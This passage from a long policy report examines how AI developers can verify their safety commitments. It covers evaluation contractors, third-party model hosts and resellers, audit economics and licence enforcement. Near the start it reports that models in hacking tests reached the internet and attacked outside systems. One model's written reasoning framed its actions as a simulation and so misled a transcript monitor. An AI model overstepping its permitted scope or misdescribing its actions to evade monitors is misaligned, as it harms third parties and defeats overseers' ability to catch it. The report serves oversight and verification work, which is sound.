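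Live monitoring can also work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar problem in the same month, in a test that began on 25 July and deliberately allowed internet access. OpenAI reports that the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and that staff contained the activity within about an hour. The monitoring responded to network traffic, so nobody had to read transcripts to tell a forbidden attack from a permitted one. The institute did not tell OpenAI until 3 August.

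An automated inspector can also be misled by a model's explanations. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors, designed to review transcripts after the event, on the most serious incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which described everything as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A human auditor who relies on a contractor's explanations runs a similar risk.

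### What Irregular declined to say

On 7 August, after three developers had confirmed incidents, a reporter asked Irregular whether any other clients were affected. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and the company could not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular also did not clarify whether its statement that there were no "current open issues" referred to faulty configurations or undisclosed incidents.

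The later disclosures show that Irregular knew of a fourth client by then. In September it said it had notified all relevant developers in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Irregular may well have owed Google confidentiality. But it claimed that its review of the incidents, published in August, followed public comments from "all relevant customers", and Google had not yet commented.

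That review gives no total number of incidents and no dates. It traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic wrote that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He also pointed out that Irregular didn't name anyone responsible for the corrections or give criteria for judging them, so "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

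Other testing firms had reason to check their own systems. METR (2026) wrote on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of models hacking third parties, and promised a fuller account. The result is reassuring, but Anthropic's experience suggests waiting for a second scan before relying on it.

### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. By the end of August it had resumed them under new rules, which it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept. It says it follows the same rules itself. They cover four things:

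- **Isolation.** By default, tests run in a hardened environment with no internet access. The only outside connection goes to the model itself, and the tester verifies the configuration before every evaluation.
- **Trial escapes.** Before the real runs, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in the environment and try to get out, under close human supervision. The tester also confirms that the exercise has a solution, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for one elsewhere.
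- **Scope.** Every prompt lists the permitted targets and actions. It gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), since a statement such as "You do not have internet access" may be false.
- **Live monitoring.** A program that knows the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes out of bounds, the program ends it and alerts a person.

The first of these rules alone would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular. None of the rules depends on finding six bad runs among 141,006, and all are exact enough to write into a contract.

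However, the rules mostly describe what testers should do, and the published version contains little about how Anthropic would know they had done it. It does not mention unannounced checks, repeat tests by someone else or access to the tester's network logs. Anthropic promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its suppliers but gave no details. Unless Anthropic does its own checks as part of that work, it will still depend on the tester's word that the environment is sealed, as it did with Irregular.

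### A right to look back

A column in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, gives the hypothetical example of a testing firm that discovers in November that one of its environments has been misconfigured since June. Its customers will want to know whether their tests ran in that environment, but many firms could not answer without a lengthy investigation. Logs may have expired, or a configuration may have changed without anyone recording which tests used it.

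The column proposes three contract terms to deal with this. The tester would keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the environment, the network rules in force, the permitted targets, the model's safeguards and whether other customers shared the system. It would notify customers of any serious defect in a configuration their runs used, even if the defect came to light during someone else's test. A customer could also require the tester to check its past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result.

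Ordinary incident clauses are narrower because they usually require notice only when something goes wrong in the customer's own project. Under one, a testing firm that found an open connection during Anthropic's work might not have to notify a small customer whose models had run on the same machines without doing any known harm. Irregular contacted the large developers within days anyway, so the new right would probably matter most to smaller customers.

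It might also have helped Anthropic if Irregular had recorded the network rules for each run. Anthropic could have asked for a list of every run with an open connection and started there, instead of using AI agents to infer from the transcripts which runs had internet access. Anthropic missed the January incident at that inference step. The record would have to show the network rules that the machines actually applied, because a copy of the intended settings would have repeated the mistake.

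The right to inspect helps only after somebody has discovered the defect. It makes the search that follows faster and more complete, but the search would still not have begun before July.

### Auditors who did not answer to the plant

Anthropic's rules and the look-back right are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. Governments and manufacturers have inspected factories for much longer, and the clearest evidence on what makes inspectors report honestly comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

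Gujarat required certain polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had good reason to underreport emissions because they could expect to lose a customer if they reported high readings.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator for two years on an experiment with 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the experiment changed the auditor's position in several ways:

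- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, which did not depend on pleasing the plant.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

The engineers also measured emissions at plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were choosing numbers that would pass.

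Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Many auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better pay and checking had changed their conduct without changing their skill. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

The experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work at the same time, so it cannot show how much each change achieved on its own. A signatory that copied only the central payment might achieve much less than the experiment did.

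More inspections do not necessarily help much either. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports a second experiment in Gujarat, which doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants by adding randomly assigned visits. Compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors who chose for themselves had been visiting the plants they suspected most, and the random visits found fewer of the extreme polluters. The economists estimate that the regulator's targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

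### What makes factory audits find violations

Clothing and electronics brands arrange thousands of audits of their suppliers' factories each year, covering issues such as working hours, child labour and fire exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when one of the auditors had visited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when the team was all male.

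These are correlations, and the study counted only the violations that auditors reported, since nobody knew the true number. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may also differ from the others in ways the data do not show. But the finding on payment agrees with the experiment in Gujarat, which makes it easier to believe. The finding on repeat visits suggests that auditors notice less at a site they know, although familiarity should help them notice more. Perhaps they have become friendly with the managers or have stopped looking in places that were fine last time.

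Weak audits can leave fatal hazards in place. On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. About three weeks earlier, the Italian firm RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that includes fire safety. RINA had relied on an inspection by a local subcontractor. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but the arson does not explain how a factory without usable exits had passed the inspection.

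A brand that relied on that certificate was relying on RINA, which in turn relied on a firm the brand had probably never heard of. Each step added another organisation that could reasonably think someone else had checked the doors. Anthropic and Irregular had only one step between them and still made a similar mistake about the internet connection.

### Equipment staged for the inspector

An inspected firm can also stage what inspectors see. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro, including one of its co-founders, with diverting servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. The indictment alleges that the servers went to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed them on. Inspectors who came to confirm that the servers were still there allegedly saw thousands of non-working copies, set out in a warehouse with labels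 from the real ones. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself.

If the allegations are true, inspectors could have carefully counted the machines and read their labels and still reached the wrong answer. An unannounced inspection would have helped, because it takes time to fill a warehouse with dummy servers. Remote attestation would also have helped, because a dummy server could not pass it.

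Unannounced inspections prevent preparation, but they may still not show how an organisation normally works. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) reports that 7.03% of patients admitted during such inspections died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the weeks before and after. The difference is small, but it suggests that staff take more care when they know someone is watching. Records from ordinary days avoid this problem, provided that the inspected firm cannot edit them.

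### From factories to test environments

The evidence on payment also applies to AI testing. If developers ask testing firms for a security certificate, the firms will choose and pay their own auditors, which is the system that failed in Gujarat. A developer can avoid this by sending its own inspector. But a developer that has made a public promise isn't neutral either, because a failure at its contractor embarrasses it too. Google's silence in August shows how a developer can learn of a failure and see no need to tell the public. For a commitment like the White House Accord, it would be better if the inspector also reported to someone outside both companies.

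Developers could approximate Gujarat's central pool by jointly paying one inspector. Four rivals used the same testing firm and shared the same fault, so one inspection could have covered all four, provided the inspector was free to tell each of them about any defect in a shared environment. Random assignment is harder to copy because it needs many qualified inspectors. Few firms can judge whether an environment will contain a model that is good at hacking, and some of those firms run such environments themselves.

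Other findings matter less here because Irregular's open connection was a mistake, and rewards for honesty do little to prevent mistakes. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, knew that their readings were false, and the men in the Supermicro indictment are accused of fraud. The findings on training and on fresh inspectors seem more relevant, since a newcomer is more likely to question something that both companies take for granted.

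Repeat checks should work better for AI tests than for factories, because a transcript stays the same and a second reader can examine exactly what the first one saw. At a factory, the smoke has gone by the time a second engineer arrives, and the plant may be burning different fuel that day. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it had kept the transcripts from January. Judging by the second experiment in Gujarat, reviewers who start with the longest runs, or with those in which the model failed to reach its target, should find more problems than reviewers who choose at random. A few random checks are still worthwhile in case the problems are in other runs.

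Unannounced tests are also easy to run in AI testing. A developer could set up a web server and, at unannounced moments, have a program inside the contractor's environment try to contact it. If the server receives a message, the environment isn't sealed. The contractor would find it hard to prepare a sealed environment just for the test if the attempts came during ordinary runs. If the fault affects every machine, one attempt will find it. If it affects one machine in 50, the developer needs about 150 attempts on randomly chosen machines to have a 95% chance of finding it, which a computer could make in an afternoon. An outside evaluator could accept these tests without losing its independence, because they check whether the environment is sealed and don't affect the evaluator's conclusions.

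The same method would not show whether a tester had chosen good exercises or reported everything it found. The factory studies help less with these questions because they relied on standards an inspector could measure, such as a limit on soot or a rule about exits. For much of AI safety testing, people have not yet agreed on what counts as competent work. A second team could repeat part of the work, as the engineers did in Gujarat, but if the two teams disagreed, a developer might not know which had done it badly.

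## Whether a breach by a host or reseller shows from outside

A developer needs a contractor's cooperation to run a test inside the contractor's systems, but it can often test a host or reseller without asking. Anyone with a credit card can open an account, send prompts and read the answers, so a developer can check a business with which it has no contract, as often as it likes, for a few dollars. But a customer sees only the text of the answers, the bill and, on some services, the probability the model gave to each token. The host controls everything that happens between prompt and reply, and it also chooses the model name attached to each reply.

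### Comparing two sets of answers

In most outside tests, the tester sends identical prompts to the suspect endpoint and to a trusted reference, such as the developer's own service or a copy of the weights on the tester's own machine. Models generate text partly at random, so two endpoints serving the same model will often answer the same prompt differently. The tester therefore repeats each prompt many times and checks whether both sets of answers could have come from one distribution, meaning the same possible answers with the same probabilities.

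Suppose, with invented counts, that the tester asks each endpoint 100 times to name a colour.

| Answer | Trusted reference | Suspect host |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 60 | 42 |
| Green | 24 | 28 |
| Red | 16 | 30 |

To check whether chance could explain the gap, the tester shuffles all 200 answers together, splits them at random into two sets of 100 and measures how much the sets differ. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much difference chance alone produces. Only about 2% of the random splits differ as much as the original two sets, so the host is probably running something different. With half as many answers in the same proportions, the figure would be about 14%, and the tester could conclude very little. The tester also has to allow for the number of hosts it examines. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm for each host and tests 40 honest hosts, it should expect to accuse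 two of them.

Longer answers need another measure, because a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, line up pairs of answers and count the positions at which they agree. Let *A* be the average agreement between two of the reference's answers, *B* the average between two of the host's, and *C* the average between one answer from each. The distance between the endpoints is

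*D* = *A* + *B* − 2*C*

If the host and the reference run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and *D* close to zero. If the reference's answers agree with each other at 12% of positions and the host's at 14%, but answers from different endpoints agree at only 9%, then *D* is 0.12 + 0.14 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.08. As before, shuffling shows whether chance could account for this value.

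Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, it detected compressed and watermarked versions of a model in a median of 77.4% of trials. It almost always detected a swap for an unrelated model, but in the hardest cases it detected a swap between two Llama models only about three-quarters of the time. It also detected retraining on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The test might therefore help detect redistributors who train out a model's refusals, although the experiment used harmless retraining.

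### Eleven endpoints out of 31

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint's answers with those from Meta's published weights, run in two standard number formats, and an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from both. They repeated each test ten times with a 1% false-alarm rate, and no audit cost more than a dollar.

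Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity failed on all four models, and Amazon's Bedrock also had several failures. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter a model's answers. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed. The team says it shared nothing with any host before publication.)

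The test measures a difference and not its cause, so the result does not mean that a third of the hosts were cheating. But the developer tested the model it released, and if a host's version behaves like another model, the results of those tests may no longer apply to what customers receive, so even an innocent difference matters to a developer that has made a safety commitment.

### Innocent causes

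Many hosts compress a model by storing its weights in a coarser number format, which isn't deceptive if they have told their customers. Software can also change a model's answers even when the weights are exactly right. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several hosts with all deliberate randomness switched off. No host's answers exactly matched those of a local copy of the same model.

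The Chinese developer Moonshot ran into this problem with its open-weight Kimi models. Users complained that the models scored worse than advertised, and Moonshot traced many of the complaints to wrong settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. It then found a marked gap between its own service and other companies' on a public benchmark, and concluded after further tests that such gaps were widespread. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the tool that Moonshot released in response, alongside its K2.6 model. The tool first confirms that a host enforces the correct settings, then runs five tests, each chosen to expose a particular kind of failure:

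- A five-minute test of reading text in images shows whether the host handles pictures at all.
- A harder set of visual questions checks how the host prepares images for the model.
- Competition mathematics problems need very long answers, which reveal memory faults and the effects of compression that short answers hide.
- A test of tool use checks whether the model calls outside programs when it should and in the right format.
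- A full programming test, which Moonshot has not published, covers longer work.

The whole set of checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models, helps the makers of the most common server software fix faults, and plans to publish a table of each host's results. This is a sensible way to deal with mistakes, since most hosts presumably want their service to work. However, none of the six checks tests refusals or other safeguards. A host could rank first in the table with a version of Kimi that answers any request, so a developer with a safety commitment would need to add its own test.

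A sensitive test can also find differences at almost every host. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek's own service with six other companies that host the same model. They asked each host 12 questions with a small set of possible answers, 600 one-word requests in all, and compared the results with the probabilities that DeepSeek's service reports. DeepSeek's service matched its own reported probabilities, and all six others failed. The largest deviation, at Alibaba's cloud, was nearly five times the smallest. The researchers say they cannot tell whether a host changed the weights, the number format or something else. They work for Tencent, whose cloud competes with several of these hosts and was not in the comparison.

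When every outside host fails a test, a failure is little evidence against any one of them, so a tester needs to know how much the answers of two honest hosts usually differ. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) provides a rough guide. Bruckner asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, a colour or a city, in four languages. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each favours certain answers. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner measured the distance between two sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

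| What Bruckner compared | Median distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers | 0.140 |
| The same model at two hosts | 0.227 |
| Two different models | 0.463 |

Changing the host shifts a model's behavior noticeably, but usually much less than changing the model does. In ten of 34 comparisons between hosts, the same model differed more across hosts than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models differed from each other. Those ten cases deserve a closer look, although updated weights or permitted compression could explain them.

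The full survey in Bruckner's method costs about 21 cents a model. With the threshold set so that both kinds of error are equally common, it wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepts 7.3% of impostors. A quick check with 120 questions has an error rate of 10.6%. When cheating is rare, false flags can outnumber correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints run the wrong model, a test with a 7.3% error rate flags about 46 of them and about 69 honest ones, so 60% of its flags are false. Real audits would probably do worse, because Bruckner calculated the error rates from answers collected in a single survey, which leaves out the extra differences between a trusted reference and another host.

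The same fingerprints could help a government contractor that does not know which model a product runs on. In Bruckner's survey, Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. He presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. Fingerprints put a model in the right family only 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for guessing, and heavy retraining can erase the resemblance. For example, one Nvidia model built on Llama looked more like Qwen. A match is a good reason to ask the supplier about the underlying model, but the lack of a match doesn't rule out a shared origin. Bruckner also had to leave out models that always reason before they answer, which limits the method's use on some of the most capable systems.

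### Substitutions that pass

When a host deliberately hides that it is serving a compressed copy of a model, the compression can be hard to detect. Cai and colleagues trained programs to tell a model's text from that of a compressed copy, but the programs were right only about 50% of the time, which is chance. In earlier work, the same approach distinguished different models about 98% of the time. Standard tests were hardly more useful. On a broad test of knowledge, a large Llama model scored 78.2% and its compressed copy 77.8%.

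Partial substitution is a more serious gap. A host can send some requests to the right model and the rest to a cheaper one, so most of the answers a tester collects are genuine. When Cai and colleagues made 20% of the answers come from a compressed model, the equality test did no better than chance. They also found the test weak on smaller models even without mixing, whereas Gao and colleagues had reported better results.

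A host that recognises a test can also behave well for as long as the test lasts.

Token probabilities are a stronger signal than text. Two models may both write "blue", but if one gave the word a probability of 61% and the other 48%, a single answer shows a difference that would take many repetitions to find from the words alone. Cai and colleagues consider probabilities the best software evidence available, though the values vary slightly with hardware and software. The tester needs its own copy of the weights, and the host has to supply the probabilities. As of March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek gave probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock gave none. A developer could require hosts to provide them, which would cost a host less than the attested hardware that Cai and colleagues recommend.

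A tester who samples only a few passages from a host may also miss its largest deviations. Wu, Ying and colleagues had each DeepSeek host write 20 passages of 500 tokens and scored how far each passage strayed from the output expected of DeepSeek's own service. StreamLake deviated least of all the hosts in a typical passage, but its worst passages had some of the largest deviations. A host whose machines are set up differently could produce this pattern by accident.

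### Twenty resellers of closed models

The evidence on resellers is newer and less reassuring. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 services that sell access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. Half charged less than the developer, and the others charged the same or more. The researchers chose questions that the real model usually got right and cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each reseller 25 of these questions, five times each, and compared its score with the official service's.

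They flagged seven of the ten cheap resellers for at least one model, and two of the other ten. If price made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, so the link with price is plausible but not established. Some individual results are much clearer. Two resellers' versions of Opus 5 answered about 41% of the questions correctly, while the official model answered at least 99% correctly.

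Even a large gap between a reseller's results and the official model's does not prove that the reseller swapped the model. One reseller that charged the official price scored 78% on Opus 5, compared with 97% for the official model, but it appeared to add a coding assistant's instructions to every request, which could have lowered the score without any substitution. Another reseller refused 29 of 135 harmless requests in the second round, while the official model refused one.

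A pass proves even less. The researchers also tested mixtures of genuine answers and answers from cheaper models. When a quarter of the answers came from an unrelated cheap model, the test detected the substitution every time, but when they came from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, it did so in only 4% of trials. A reseller could apparently send one Astra request in four to Luna with little risk that this test would expose it.

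The researchers retested 35 of the 36 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later. Nine failed both times, five that had failed now passed, and two that had passed now failed. One reseller that had matched the official Astra in the first round sometimes answered in the second that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and sometimes answered the same question correctly. Part of its traffic may have been going to an older model. Because results can change within weeks, even a genuine pass would soon be out of date as evidence of a reseller's conduct.

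A reseller's bill can reveal things that the model's answers do not. For one request that the official service counted as 36 input tokens, two resellers reported 4,416, and two others had surpluses of nearly the same size. The resellers may have been adding a long set of hidden instructions, though false accounting would look the same. At one reseller where the researchers could compare the charges with the account balance, the customer paid for the extra tokens. Hidden instructions matter to a developer because they can change how a model behaves without changing the model.

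Four resellers also returned a total of 30 attempts to use a tool, 24 of them from one reseller, although the request had forbidden all tool use. None occurred in the second round. The researchers executed none of the attempts, but a customer's software might have. They confirmed no malicious insertions by resellers in 3,332 answers to simple programming requests. However, they read only the answers that automated screens flagged as suspicious, so they may have missed some cases. If the answers are independent, the rate of cases that this method would confirm is below about 0.09% with 95% confidence.

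*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an earlier study of unofficial resellers, reached a similar conclusion using two different methods. At one reseller, both the equality test and a fingerprinting tool found that the reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official versions. The study adds that passing the equality test does not certify a reseller as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

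Neither study gives a rate for the whole market. Wu, Zhao and colleagues searched in English, included only services that accepted credit cards or PayPal, and sent every request from the United States. These choices probably excluded many of the resellers that developers worry about most.

### Breaches that leave the answers unchanged

Everything so far concerns what the endpoint returns, but a host can break several common promises without changing the answers to ordinary queries.

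A misuse classifier normally acts only on forbidden requests, so a host that switches it off will still give the same answers about recipes or spreadsheets. To detect the change, a tester has to send something the classifier should block. *Real Money, Fake Models* included two standard collections of harmful requests in its comparisons. But if the model itself refuses such a request, the tester can't tell whether the classifier is still running behind it. Makers of antivirus software solved a similar problem by agreeing on a harmless test file that every product should report as a virus. A developer could choose a harmless phrase that its classifier must always block, and send it to each host every day. This would show that the classifier is connected for the account that sent the phrase, but not that the host had left the classifier's sensitivity unchanged or that other customers' requests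 pass through it.

A host or reseller that keeps prompts it promised to delete still gives normal answers, so the breach doesn't show in them. Wu, Zhao and colleagues excluded data retention from their study for this reason. Resellers can have a financial motive to keep prompts. Lawfare reports that some Chinese resellers sell logs of their users' requests and answers to model developers as training material. To check for retention, a tester could include in its prompts a web address that appears nowhere else. A visit to that address months later would probably mean that somebody had kept the prompt and read it, but the lack of a visit would not show whether the prompt had been kept.

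Promises about who may use a model are even harder to check from outside, because the answer to a question is the same whether a permitted company or a forbidden one asked it. A developer can test a reseller's screening by trying to open an account in the name of a customer the reseller should refuse, much as inspectors send teenagers to buy alcohol. If the reseller accepts, the developer knows that the screening failed, but not how many real customers got in the same way.

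### How resellers hide their customers

A developer can also look for evidence in the traffic arriving at its own service. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) shows how much a developer can learn from this traffic and how much work that takes. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but it accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. It attributes about 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

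Anthropic says the Chinese companies bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts across its service and the cloud platforms. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

No single account stood out, because the sixteen million exchanges averaged only about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts, which a busy legitimate customer could easily produce. The individual prompts looked harmless too. Anthropic gives the example of a request to act as an expert data analyst, which forms a pattern when slight variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts through shared payment methods, synchronised timing, IP addresses and other request metadata. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity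 on their platforms.

This method works best against very large customers. A forbidden customer who sends 50 requests a week through a reseller leaves no pattern to find. The method also depends on records that only the developer, the cloud companies and the resellers hold, and on some clouds the developer cannot see the prompts at all. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's conclusions without those records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

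The American government made a similar accusation on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's three. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies say the campaigns had begun by late 2024 and think the Chinese government probably knew of them. The targets included GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude. According to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*, services that combine many customers' requests scramble the details that would identify each user. The agencies therefore want developers, cloud hosts and these services to compare what they see, as Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory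 on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* explains. That is probably the only way to track a customer who spreads requests over several platforms, though it means sharing information about many innocent customers too.

China rejects the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the country's AI rests on its own technological strength, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said Washington had politicised distillation, a normal technical and commercial matter, to suppress competition (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). After an earlier accusation against Moonshot in July, the ministry had both denied that Chinese companies distilled American models and argued that companies in both countries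 widely use the technique (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

If a company obtained Claude through an account opened under a false identity, it broke Anthropic's terms, whatever it did with the answers. The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the American agencies also call the technique legitimate, but this does not answer the complaint about false accounts. The evidence of whether the company used a false identity is in private records.

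The reseller's paying customers may also be victims. Lawfare reports prices 70% to 90% below the official ones, which resellers can offer partly by collecting free trial credits in bulk and splitting one subscription among several users. Some charge for an advanced model and supply a cheaper one. A developer looking for such resellers could start with customers who feel cheated.

### Which obligations a customer can test

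A signatory can sort its hosts' and resellers' obligations by how much an ordinary account reveals.

| Obligation | What a customer can test | What needs access inside |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the named model | Wholesale substitution, by comparing answers with a reference | Occasional substitution, or a swap for a close relative |
| Leave the weights as released | Some compression and retraining, without the cause | The number format and the files in use |
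| Pass requests on unaltered | Surplus tokens and forbidden tool calls | The text the reseller actually sent |
| Keep the misuse classifier on | Whether it blocks an agreed harmless phrase | Its settings, and whether it covers every customer |
| Delete prompts | A leak, if a trap happens to catch one | Storage, backups and staff access |
| Refuse forbidden customers | Whether a test purchase succeeds | The list of real customers |

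The items in the top half of the table are much easier to test than those in the bottom half, but safety commitments mostly concern the bottom half. For example, a developer that promises to keep its model away from certain users cannot confirm this by asking the model questions.

Outside tests are still worth running on every host because they cost little, and a failure shows the signatory which hosts are worth paying to inspect properly. The signatory should repeat a failed test before accusing anybody, since a second test will expose most failures caused by random sampling. An innocent difference in software, however, will produce the same failure every time. To rule that out, the signatory has to ask the host which weights, number format and settings it uses, then try the same configuration on its own machines. If the outputs match, the host has probably told the truth. If the host refuses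 to say, the signatory needs a contractual right to find out, which it will often have against a cloud company but rarely against a reseller.

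## What can be enforced after a breach

A developer that catches a cloud host serving the wrong model can often act the same day, because it knows the host, has a contract with it and usually controls something the host wants. If the developer instead finds its open-weight model on a stranger's website, with the refusals trained out, it can rely only on the licence that came with the download, which a court might not enforce.

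### Remedies against a known counterparty

The quickest remedy is to revoke an access key, the secret code that a customer's software sends with each request. A developer that runs its own service can do this in seconds, without going to court.

Damages take much longer to obtain. They also suit safety promises badly, because courts generally award them only for financial losses the claimant can prove. If a testing firm runs half the agreed tests and no accident follows, the developer has lost little more than the price of the missing tests, even though it has broken its public promise. The penalty, *F*, is then about the same as the firm's gain, *G*, so cheating pays whenever the chance of detection is below 100%. Many business contracts also cap the supplier's liability, often at about a year's fees.

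Companies can avoid this problem by fixing a sum in advance. Dunlop lost to Selfridge in 1915 because the two had no contract, but in 1914 it had won against a dealer that had signed its terms. The House of Lords upheld the agreed £5 for each tyre sold below the set price, because undercutting harmed Dunlop by an amount nobody could measure exactly. English courts now enforce such a sum unless it is out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest, while American courts generally ask whether it was a reasonable estimate of the loss. A developer's interest in keeping a safety promise is also real and hard to measure, so a moderate charge for each skipped check has a good chance of being upheld.

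If a host keeps serving a withdrawn model after the contract has ended, the developer can ask a court for an injunction ordering it to stop. The court can fine a host that disobeys, which the developer cannot do. But even an emergency order usually takes days, and the developer has to persuade the judge that money would not make up for the harm.

### How a licence tries to bind every copy

The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off a user's access by revoking a key, so its licence has to bind people with whom it has no direct dealings. Permissive licences do little to bind them, but restrictive ones require anyone who redistributes the model to pass on the licence terms.

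Meta's licence for its Llama models is the best-known example. Meta (2023) required anyone who distributed Llama 2, or a model derived from it, to give the recipient a copy of the agreement. In August 2026, Llama 4 was still the newest family that Meta listed under such a licence. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires redistributors to keep an attribution notice with every copy and to begin the name of any derived model with "Llama". Users must also follow the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, in which Meta asks people to report violations. These reports are one of the few ways Meta could learn of a violation.

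Under the licence, anyone who uses or distributes any part of the model accepts its terms. Even the tenth person in a chain of copies is therefore supposed to have an agreement directly with Meta, which would avoid the problem that defeated Dunlop. Under the termination clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, Meta can end the agreement for any breach, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. Meta holds the right to sue on these terms, so someone harmed by a forbidden use would need a separate claim, such as negligence.

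Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) let people use and share a model freely except for listed purposes. According to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), nearly all of them forbid discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Their share of the licensed models on Hugging Face rose from 1% in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024. It appears to have fallen by 2025, since *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports 12.1% for RAILs and 61.5% for open-source licences.

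The RAIL that accompanied the early Stable Diffusion image models goes further than Llama's licence in requiring a redistributor to write the forbidden uses into its own agreement with each recipient as an enforceable term. Both the original developer and the redistributor should therefore be able to sue. The requirement also applies to companies that only let customers use the model remotely, and to models trained to imitate it. The licence grants rights only on its conditions, so a user who breaks them loses the permission, even though no general clause ends the licence after misuse. The developer also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but has no practical way to do so on a computer it cannot reach.

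### Whether anyone owns the weights

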